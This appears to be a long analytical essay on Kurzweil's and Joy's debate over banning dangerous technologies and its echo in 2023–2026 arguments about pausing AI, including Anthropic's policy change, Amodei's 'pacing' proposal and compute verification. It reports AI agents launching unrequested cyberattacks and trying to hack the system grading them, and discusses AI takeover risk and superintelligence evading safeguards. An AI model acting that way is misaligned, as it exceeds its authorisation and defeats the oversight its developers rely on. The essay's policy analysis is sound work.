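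Recognising one of these arguments does not refute it. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) accepts that evidence sometimes supports them, although people often offer them as speculation. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, pointed out that they can carry extremely urgent warnings. He also noted that Hirschman's later book examined a matching set of progressive arguments, including the futility of trying to hold back history. Kurzweil's belief in inevitable progress is at least as close to that argument as to anything a reactionary would say. Joy also argued from perversity when he claimed that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

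Hirschman's more useful claim is that side effects usually cancel only part of a reform's benefit. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less careful and so cause some accidents, but he considered it very unlikely that they would increase the total number of fatal accidents. In the formula for bans, a partial offset like this corresponds to a result above zero but below 1. He had also checked one claim that a reform had backfired. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform law said that it had led landowners to evict the tenants it was supposed to help. When he went through the historical record, he found that the law had achieved several useful things and did not deserve its reputation.

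He expected perverse effects to be uncommon partly because governments make policy in small, repeated steps and can correct their mistakes. This is a good reason for optimism about seat belt laws, because anyone can count road deaths, but a much weaker one for bans on research that can continue in secret. The Soviet biological weapons programme broke the 1972 convention for nearly two decades, and other governments learned its full extent only when scientists who had worked in it defected.

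## Defensive development in place of restraint

Kurzweil proposed building defences against the dangers that he and Joy both feared, and this gave him a further objection to broad bans. He argued that people who abandon a field also abandon the knowledge they would need to protect themselves against it.

### The 2005 programme

Kurzweil proposed spending tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, which he put at less than 1 per cent of GDP. By comparison, Project BioShield, which Congress approved in 2004 to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, had a budget of $5.6 billion over ten years. Most of the spending he proposed would go to antiviral medicines at first, with more for the other dangers as molecular manufacturing and strong AI came closer. He also wanted random blood tests for unknown pathogens, a stronger World Health Organization, temporary moratoriums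 with well-defined targets, and wide powers for the police and intelligence agencies.

Faster approval of medicines was central to the plan. Kurzweil told Congress in 2003 that "a bioterrorist does not need to put his 'innovations' through the FDA", while the scientists developing defences do. He also complained that nobody could test such defences on people, since doctors can't infect volunteers with a deadly virus, and said officials were discussing whether to accept animal studies instead. The FDA had already adopted a rule allowing this in 2002. In 2018 it used the rule to approve tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox, based on evidence from infected monkeys and rabbits and safety tests in healthy people. But a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo found in 2024 that the drug did not help patients with mpox, a related disease, recover faster. Faster approval can put a defence in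 the stockpile sooner but leave people relying on one that doesn't work.

### Whether a ban disarms defenders

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reduces the claim about defences to two premises, that attempts to block the research will fail and that they will slow responsible groups' work on defences more than they slow anyone else. Kurzweil's reason for the second premise was that most of the people who build defences would obey a ban and so lose easy access to the tools they need.

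Both premises are necessary. If everyone obeyed a ban on self-replicating nanobots, there would be no hostile nanobots to defend against. Biology is different because dangerous viruses also arise in nature. Even if no terrorist ever broke a ban on biotechnology, the world would still face new kinds of influenza and would have fewer ways to fight them. Kurzweil's claim is therefore much stronger for biotechnology than for nanotechnology, the example he used most.

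Freitas and Merkle support the claim that a ban disarms defenders with a historical example from the law professor Glenn Reynolds. In 1875 Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets, and as a result, Reynolds wrote, "German missiles bombarded London rather than the other way around." The law did hamper British rocket enthusiasts. However, Britain had no way to stop a V-2 rocket in flight, and building its own rockets would not have given it one, though it might have provided a means of retaliation. The claim concerns only knowing how to stop a weapon, which can be quite separate from knowing how to make one.

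Vaccines provide better support. The covid vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Katalin Karikó, who did much of the early work, hoped to use it to treat disease in general and struggled for years to get grants. A government that had shut down most biotechnology research in 2000, and spared only work it recognised as defensive, could easily have stopped her.

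Kurzweil's favourite evidence was the computer virus. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but programmers kept responding to new ones. In 2000 Kurzweil put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit from computers and networks, though he gave no calculation. Critics pointed out that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this helped his case, because more people are willing to release a virus that is unlikely to kill, and fewer resources go into stopping it. That is a reasonable point about effort, but it leaves out how the defenders succeeded. They usually studied a virus after it had infected some machines, then sent a fix to the rest, and owners could restore lost data from a backup. Joy, who had worked on computer networks for 25 years, noted that uncontrolled copying there at worst disables a machine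 or takes down a network. No backup can restore people who have died, and Kurzweil himself wrote that people cannot rely on trial and error against dangers that threaten everyone.

### Joy's objections to shields

Joy thought GNR technologies were too powerful for anyone to build shields against them in time. He compared such shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to stop Soviet nuclear missiles. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who had been privy to discussions of that plan, thought local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but he considered the idea of a shield over the whole country nonsense.

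A defence that misses a few per cent of its targets is a bigger problem with replicators than with missiles. A shield that stops 97 of 100 missiles saves most of the places they were aimed at. If a defence destroys 99 per cent of a population of nanobots in a single sweep, and the survivors double every hundred seconds, the population returns to its original size in fewer than seven doublings, or about eleven minutes. A defence against replicators therefore has to operate continuously and destroy them faster than they multiply.

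Joy also thought developing shields would have side effects at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. Clarke had suggested that a total missile defence might be possible in a century or so, but that developing it would produce weapons so terrible that nobody would bother with missiles. Drexler had proposed an active shield of nanomachines to protect the biosphere. Joy objected that nothing could prevent the shield from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. Late in 2000, after reading a more detailed proposal by Robert Freitas, he called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone deploying it.

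Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system because of the risk of autoimmune disease, since a person without one would die within weeks. This shows that a defence can be worth having even if it sometimes does harm. But the comparison has limits. Human immune systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, as countless animals with worse ones died. An autoimmune disease also harms one patient at a time, whereas a malfunctioning planetary immune system could harm everyone at once. And people need immune systems because germs are already everywhere, while Joy wanted to keep the artificial germs from existing, which would remove the need for a defence against them.

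The reply also doesn't answer Joy's point about timing. An immune system helps only if it is in place when the infection arrives. Kurzweil agreed that people could not wait until an attack began to think about a defence, since he expected the last phase of the worst attack to take ninety minutes. Yet he also told Congress that building specific defences against nanobots was premature, because nobody knew what those defences would have to stop. He compared it to writing antivirus software before the first computer virus. He expected the immune system to emerge anyway, through gradual responses to each new threat. That can work if the early threats are small, but not if the first serious one could leave nobody alive to respond.

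Kurzweil's statements can be reconciled if careful laboratories could learn to make replicators some years before anyone else and use those years to test defences. The plan then depends on how long their lead lasts. In 2003 he said that defences needed to stay "one or more steps ahead" of destructive technologies. By 2005 he had added that defences might be "no more than a quick step behind", which could be good enough against a computer virus but would be frightening with nanobots.

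Even the fast response to Covid took most of a year. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines in December. No earlier vaccine had gone from design to use nearly so quickly, but by then the virus had killed well over a million people. A virus that spread as easily and killed most of its victims would have done far more damage in those eleven months, so rapid vaccine development would need help from measures that slow the spread.

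### Freitas's estimates

Soon after Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) examined whether a defence against nanobots could succeed in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. "Ecophagy" is his word for replicators eating the biosphere. Replicators give off heat as they work. If they used as much energy as he thought likely, and multiplied slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need about twenty months to consume all life. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to detect, but defenders would have less time to respond.

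He also gave a condition for holding an outbreak steady with defenders that cannot copy themselves. If the hostile nanobots take a time *τ* to replicate, and a defender takes a time *t* to find and disable one of them, then

mass of defenders ≥ (*t*/*τ*) × mass of attackers.

If a nanobot takes a thousand seconds to replicate (*τ*) and a defender takes ten seconds to find and destroy one (*t*), the defenders need only 1 per cent of the attackers' mass. Freitas expected *t* to be much shorter than *τ*, partly because destroying a complex machine is easier than building one. But *t* includes search time, and if finding each nanobot took a day, the defenders would need about 86 times the attackers' mass. A small defence would therefore suffice only if sentinels were nearly everywhere before an attack started.

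Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while the attackers were still multiplying: they could prepare in advance, they would not have to replicate and fight at the same time, and they could do more damage with fewer resources. Once the attackers stopped multiplying and began to destroy, only the advantage of preparation would remain in full. He also assumed that both sides had equally good technology. His paper makes it more plausible that a finished shield would work, but does not show that anyone would finish one in time.

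*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply posted to a mailing list in May 2000, predicted that the first military uses of advanced nanotechnology would be better jet fighters and mass-produced nuclear weapons, long before nanobots fought each other. Even if Freitas was right in every detail, people would have to survive that arms race first. Defences against one danger can't justify developing a technology that creates several, unless there is also an answer to the others.

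### Open fields and licensed laboratories

Freitas thought defence was compatible with restricting some research. He called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that could forage and copy themselves in the wild. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained heat, and a long research programme on countermeasures. Computer simulations of replicators would continue because he considered them essential preparation. The moratorium would allow time to develop defences, whereas Kurzweil usually described relinquishment as a distraction from developing them.

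Some dangerous experiments might also be safe in a sealed laboratory. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* revisits Drexler's idea of building one for assemblers. A few cubic microns would be plenty of room for a device a micron across, and a wall one centimetre thick would be as thick relative to the device as a wall of several kilometres is to a person. A small spark could instantly burn up the device. Researchers could try almost anything inside without a committee's approval. Nobody can make a virus laboratory nearly as secure, because people have to work in it and can carry an infection home.

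Smallpox research shows that restricted work can still produce defences. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept the virus, and a World Health Organization committee reviews proposed experiments. Scientists at the American laboratory tested the drug tecovirimat against the live virus. The rest of virology stayed open, so the drug's developers could do most of their work on less dangerous related viruses. Kurzweil and Joy similarly proposed sharing the 1918 influenza genome only with scientists with security assurances.

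Licensing also has dangers, since it concentrates deadly skills among people everyone has to trust. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him. Foreign governments may also suspect that a closed defensive laboratory is making weapons, an accusation the Soviet Union made against the United States.

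Nobody can predict which research will turn out to be defensive. The case of messenger RNA therefore suggests fine-grained relinquishment, in which governments license a short list of dangerous materials and experiments and leave everything else open. The argument about disarming defenders is thus a good objection to closing a whole field, but a weak one to closing the parts that most help an attacker. By December 2003 Joy was also talking about defenders, telling *Wired* that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", according to Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today*. A restriction that slowed everyone except licensed defenders would be one way to provide that head start.

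### Surveillance

Defenders also need to know who or what is about to attack. Kurzweil noted that intelligence agencies were already searching telephone calls and internet traffic for keywords, and he wanted them to have the most powerful technology available. He discussed an encryption "trapdoor" that would let the authorities read protected messages, with courts and legislatures to prevent abuse. He was sympathetic to arresting suspected terrorists before they committed a crime, but he admitted that tyrants use the same reasoning, and he saw no technical solution to this dilemma.

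This is awkward for Kurzweil, who opposed broad relinquishment partly because it would require a totalitarian state. He could answer that a government can look for a few killers without controlling all of science, and that elected politicians and judges can limit what it does. The difference is real, but the safeguards may be weaker than he hoped. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls with a secret court's approval. The next year, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

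Defending against nanobots would be much more intrusive, and a greater threat to freedom, than using a satellite that measures heat without revealing anyone's opinions, or a confidential blood test that detects a virus without recording whose blood it is. Freitas calculated that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ nanorobots, with a total volume of about a thousand cubic metres. Many of them would be inside people. Kurzweil himself warned that a government or an extremist group could use nanobots in food or water to monitor and even control what people think, but his planetary immune system would put similar machines everywhere with official permission.

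Leaving a field open can also increase the need for surveillance, because the police have to watch everyone able to do the dangerous work instead of a few licensed laboratories. Kurzweil compared a ban enforced by a dictatorship with open research in a free society, but he did not compare the surveillance his own defences would need with the surveillance a limited ban would need.

### The exception for strong AI

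Kurzweil ended his 2005 programme by conceding that its measures "will be inadequate to deal with the danger from pathological R (strong AI)". He thought a greater intelligence would always find a way round safeguards designed by a lesser one. The broadcast architecture, for instance, works only because the nanobots it controls are too simple to evade it.

Kurzweil's main strategy was to spread good values, such as liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge, through society. He expected AI to develop within that society and eventually inside people's bodies and brains, and so to share its values "because it will be us". He admitted that this strategy was vague and not foolproof. It also relies on society having values worth copying. But Kurzweil's case for defences assumes that some people want to kill millions, and he acknowledged that there seemed to be no consensus on what human values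 should be.

He also wanted AI to develop openly in a free market, in small steps that customers could accept or reject. He thought secret government programmes and the underground work that would inevitably accompany them would be more dangerous. Small steps help when people can notice and correct a mistake before the next step. But customers mostly judge whether a product is useful to them, so they have less reason to reject one that endangers other people. They also can't easily tell how a system will behave once it is much more capable. Kurzweil cited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that nobody could recall an AI able to improve itself, so its makers would have to "get it right the first time". If Yudkowsky is right, people couldn't correct mistakes gradually at that stage, when they would most need to.

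This concession weakens Kurzweil's general argument. When his character in the dialogue says that strong AI will protect people from hostile nanobots, the machine-breaker Ned Ludd adds, "Assuming it's on our side", and Kurzweil's character agrees. Each defence in his sequence, from nanobots to strong AI, thus brings a greater danger, and he had no technical defence to offer against strong AI itself. He could still argue that nobody can stop AI, that stopping it would sacrifice cures, or that a ban would leave its development to worse people. But he could not argue, as he did about viruses and nanobots, that restraint is unnecessary because defences will keep up.

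## The same claims in arguments against AI pauses

Kurzweil did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, although he had no technical defence to offer against strong AI, which might make it seem the best candidate for restraint. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published the letter in March, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

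### The six-month pause

In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) said the criterion for a pause, "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague to be practical. He also thought those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He saw tremendous benefits from AI in medicine, education and renewable energy, and believed people could address the signers' concerns "in a more tailored way".

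Most of this argument comes from Kurzweil's reply to Joy. The fear of falling behind is a milder form of his warning about economic suicide, the medical benefits replace his example of cancer patients, and the tailored measures correspond to fine-grained relinquishment. He left out his warnings about a totalitarian state and underground laboratories, which he needed less because rivals who rejected a voluntary pause could continue openly.

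The complaint about vagueness is new, and it was fair, because the signers gave no measure of power and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing it used to train GPT-4. But the problem was easy to fix. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union later set 10²⁵ as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks. Counting operations measures danger only crudely, since better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing, but an inspector can do it.

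The proposed pause was a moratorium on one activity, not broad relinquishment. The signers wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general, and they wanted the laboratories to spend the six months agreeing on safety rules. Doctors and teachers could have kept using GPT-4, and researchers could have kept improving less powerful systems. Kurzweil had accepted such moratoriums in principle in 2005, as long as they were well defined. He could consistently say that this one wasn't, but then he needed only to suggest a better definition. His appeal to lost benefits, which he had first made against permanently abandoning a field, adds little against a six-month delay. He also worked at Google, one of the companies that would have had to pause.

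His statement does not describe the tailored measures. He mentioned taking part in a 2017 conference at Asilomar, where the Future of Life Institute had gathered AI researchers to agree on principles. Two of these were that developers should place strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves, and that competing teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Both principles seem sensible, but they were voluntary.

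Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, but for the opposite reason. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite worldwide halt. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the month he signed. No major laboratory paused, so the episode provides no evidence about whether a company that stopped would have lost its position.

### Kurzweil's later position

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecast that AI would reach human level by 2029. He still considered developing AI a moral imperative because of the disease and poverty it could end. He told the *Observer* that year that people should monitor what AI does, but that simply opposing it was not sensible given how profound its advantages were.

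In 2005 Kurzweil relied mainly on AI absorbing society's values to make it safe, but his 2024 book describes technical methods for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In one, two AI systems debate and point out each other's errors to a human judge. In another, people use weaker systems to help them train stronger ones, then repeat the process. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop both methods in 2018, when they were colleagues at OpenAI, and both called for slower AI development in 2026.

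### Three different proposals

People use "pause" for very different proposals. In a unilateral halt, one company or country stops while the others continue. In a coordinated slowdown, the leading developers together limit their pace or stop for a time. A permanent ban would forbid some kind of AI everywhere with no end date. The table shows how Kurzweil's claims apply to each.

| Claim | Unilateral halt | Coordinated slowdown | Permanent worldwide ban |
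|---|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | Plainly false, since one company can decide to stop | Uncertain, since a few companies and at least two governments must agree | Most plausible |
| It sacrifices cures | Small loss, since others go on working | Cures arrive months or years later | Some cures may never arrive |
| It leaves the work to worse people | Strongest objection | Depends on who stays outside and how far behind they are | Gets stronger as secret work gets cheaper |
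| It disarms defenders | The company loses access to the most advanced models | Safety research continues on existing models | Safety research continues, but never on stronger models |

Some proposals fall between the last two columns. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that people could do so safely. The prohibition could last for decades, but it has conditions for ending, so it is a moratorium under the definition used here.

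### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Three months before the pause letter, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace challenged the claim that slowing AI is impossible. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she wrote that people worried about extinction were willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious. By slowing down, she meant less progress overall, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, or a halt to certain kinds of system until people could be confident of their safety. She had no strong view on whether anyone should do these things, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

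She mainly argued that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If people can neglect penicillin for a decade by accident, they can presumably hold back a dangerous technology on purpose. She also pointed out that an AI that would destroy its owners is worth nothing to them, so nobody should have an economic incentive to build it.

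The second point is true only if the owners know what they have. A company improving a profitable system sees revenue rise until it loses control of the system, and it may disagree with its critics about how close it is to that point. Grace acknowledged this and replied that people have also held back technologies that looked very valuable. Penicillin is a weaker guide to AI than it first appears, because no company was earning billions from it in 1928.

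Grace suspected that people treat a temporary halt as no halt at all, and a rule that would miss some dangerous projects as worthless. Kurzweil's word "inevitable" encourages this mistake. Slowing AI also doesn't require a world government. Her list of measures includes persuading researchers and funders to withdraw, restricting the supply of chips, changing how journals publish results, and agreeing in advance on what laboratories will do if certain dangers appear.

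### Anthropic's change of policy

Some companies had already made a commitment of that last kind, promising to halt on their own under certain conditions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

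Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This combines two of Kurzweil's claims, that restraint leaves the work to less responsible people and that it disarms defenders. Anthropic did not credit Kurzweil, and its competitive position is enough to explain why it arrived at the same argument.

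Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a company announcement. It had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards also seemed beyond any single company, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, which RAND had judged "currently not possible".

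Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is sound but limited. A company that stops alone causes little delay if several others are close behind. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet happened, and every other leading company could use the same argument. If each waits for the rest, all of them continue, including any that would prefer to stop. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the head of Google DeepMind had voiced similar concerns.

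A conditional promise avoids this trap. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed one. When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume once they had adequate precautions. The new Anthropic policy contains a weaker version, with commitments that apply when the company is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. Such promises address the problem of rivals better than stopping alone or refusing to stop.

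### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Seven months later the head of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down. Many employees of leading AI companies already wanted something similar. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the signatory list posted by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work.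 The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could seize control of computers across the whole internet.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, as some banks do with their supervisors, so that the evaluators could check its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other people, and competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to hold back their products, so he wanted the government's help.

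In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) insisted that pacing does not mean halting. He argued that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because its benefits are so large. His position resembles Kurzweil's distinction between broad and fine-grained restraint. However, he proposes to limit the rate of progress across the whole frontier (the most capable models), and his suggested law includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If governments could enforce such a limit, they could presumably enforce a lower one for a few months, so he needs a further reason for calling a pause infeasible.

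The best argument against a long pause is that it could give up the lead. Suppose American companies would need twelve months to build a dangerous system and Chinese companies would need 21. The Americans could spend up to nine extra months on safety work without falling behind, but a longer pause would lose the lead. They could pause for longer if the Chinese companies progress partly by copying American models, because the pause would slow those companies too. The argument also assumes that arriving first is useful. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. A country gains nothing by building a system first if nobody can control it.

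Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is hard to reconcile with its February policy. If one company's pause makes the world less safe because careless developers continue, so does one company's decision to stop. He could reply that a public halt by a leading company would shock governments into acting. That may be right, but the same would have been true of the pause the company promised in 2023.

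### The reaction

Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably. Altman described AI development as "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support. This is more agreement among competitors than one would expect from Kurzweil's argument from competition, though a company that says everyone should slow down gives up nothing until the others agree.

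The White House was much less receptive. Within two days, President Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He did not want to give up the American lead over China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely before a serious incident, since Congress was also divided.

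China's government also objected to Amodei's essay, denouncing his proposal as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook", according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). The objection is understandable, because Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the American lead and to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The Soviet Union had objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

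Even so, both governments were more flexible than these statements suggest. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's attitude. During Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By November it had also issued an accord on superintelligence which, by Amodei's account, recommended measures similar to his outside evaluators. A hotline falls far short of a slowdown, but governments that expect only to race have little reason to tell each other about accidents.

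Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, criticised the slowdown for a different reason. He agreed that companies were proceeding without adequate care, but he found the sincere worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. In his view, any person, company or country competing for limited resources can become grandiose and self-protective, so there is no reliably good group to entrust with the technology. This is a problem both for Amodei, who wants democratic countries and careful companies to keep their lead, and for Kurzweil, whose claim about bans assumes that the people who would obey one are the responsible ones.

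Dave Karpf, a political scientist, took the danger of a commercial race more seriously and drew a different conclusion from Anthropic's self-interest. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from rules that kept every company in its current position. He thought this was a reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace. Amodei had also asked for government involvement, so the two disagree more about how far to trust Amodei than about the aim.

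### Christiano's argument for pausing early

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, he said that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of AI taking over in that time closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and significantly above 10 if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised his view as a 50 per cent chance that going ahead as fast as possible ends disastrously.

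Christiano's case for pausing starts from the same worry about rivals that others use to argue against a pause. As AI takes over more AI research, progress could become so fast that developers lose the ability to control what they are building. They might notice and want to stop, but the laboratories' security is weak, and by then a rival could have stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the methods used to produce it. Stopping would no longer be safe, because the rival would continue. He therefore wants developers to pause progress on algorithms now, before they have anything so dangerous to steal, and resume once they can protect it.

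This considerably weakens the usual objection. Racing keeps a country ahead of its rivals only if they cannot copy the result, and if its security is careless, its progress helps them too. But it is hard to decide when the pause should end. If protection against the best state hackers is currently impossible, as RAND judged, a pause that waited for it could last much longer than a year. Christiano might accept a lower standard, but he would then have to accept some risk of theft.

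Theft also changes how underground development could work. Kurzweil imagined outlaws slowly rediscovering forbidden knowledge, but a thief who copies a finished model immediately gains years of work by the world's best laboratories and needs only enough chips to run it. As development done in the open advances, thieves can steal more capable models.

### Chips, data centres and hidden training

Joy feared GNR because people would need only knowledge to use it, but building the most capable AI has so far also required advanced chips and large data centres. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips used for advanced AI. Large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that outsiders can find them.

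A rough calculation suggests that training such a model would be hard to hide. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16,000 chips need about ten weeks. A secret group of 1,000 chips would need about three years, or thirty years for a model that took ten times as much computing. A government could hide such a project, but a terrorist organisation working in a basement could not carry it out.

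But researchers keep reducing the amount of computing required. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years the secret group would need an eighth as much computing and could finish in four and a half months instead of three years. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was close to the best at the time. It trained the model in about two months on 2,048 chips that had been weakened to comply with American export rules. A limit on chips alone would therefore gradually fail, which is a reason for Christiano to focus on algorithms.

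A pause on algorithms is a restriction on knowledge, like the one Joy proposed, and compliance is much harder to check. Researchers can have an idea anywhere, and satellites can't detect it. But they usually need many experiments to find out whether it works, so limits on computing would still slow them down.

Some people could do without most of this by starting from other people's models. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000 questions, with worked answers from a Google model, to improve the mathematical reasoning of a model that anyone could download. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Once a company releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards.

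These shortcuts help a hidden group with some goals more than others. Misusing an existing model doesn't require a large data centre, and a pause on training stronger models would not prevent it. Distillation alone cannot take a group beyond the frontier, because there is no stronger model to copy, and a pause would also deprive the group of future models to copy. The underground claim is therefore weak against a pause of a year or two on the largest training runs, but much stronger against a permanent ban, because the hidden group would have decades in which chips and methods improved.

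Researchers have done serious work on verification since the pause letter. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. Developers would keep a record of each training run, inspectors would check that the recorded run could have produced those weights, and governments would track chip purchases so that nobody could build up a large stock unnoticed. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. But most of the equipment did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined attacker.

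Amodei's outside evaluators could start sooner and might notice forbidden research that uses few chips. But they can work only in companies that let them in, and a government building AI in secret would keep them out. So a treaty between the United States and China would also need the technical methods, or enough spies to replace those methods.

### Delayed cures

The investor Marc Andreessen made the most extreme appeal to lost benefits in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and called deaths that undeveloped AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He cited Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by name and wanted people to speed up technology deliberately to fulfil it. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had objected to the six-month pause more moderately, pointing to new uses of AI in health care, education and food.

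Amodei also appeals to cures, and he has personal reasons. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow down, because the delay would be a year or two and he thinks it could greatly reduce the risk.

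By the earlier calculation, a one-year delay to a technology that would end all deaths breaks even if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. If Christiano's estimate of 10 per cent is right and a takeover would kill everyone, the pause needs to remove only about a thirteenth of the risk. But a takeover might leave many people alive, and Christiano may be far too pessimistic. If the true risk is 1 per cent, the pause would have to remove three-quarters of it, which would be hard to do in one year. Bostrom's paper on timing, which also counts only people already alive, often favours a short pause late in development.

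The loss would last longer if a pause became permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this could happen. It attributes recent progress mostly to rapidly growing investment and holds that investors who lost their momentum would not easily return. A pause would then bring on an "AI winter", a period in which funding dries up, and perhaps nobody would ever build superintelligence. The post's line "if no one builds it, everyone dies" reverses the title of a recent book by Yudkowsky.

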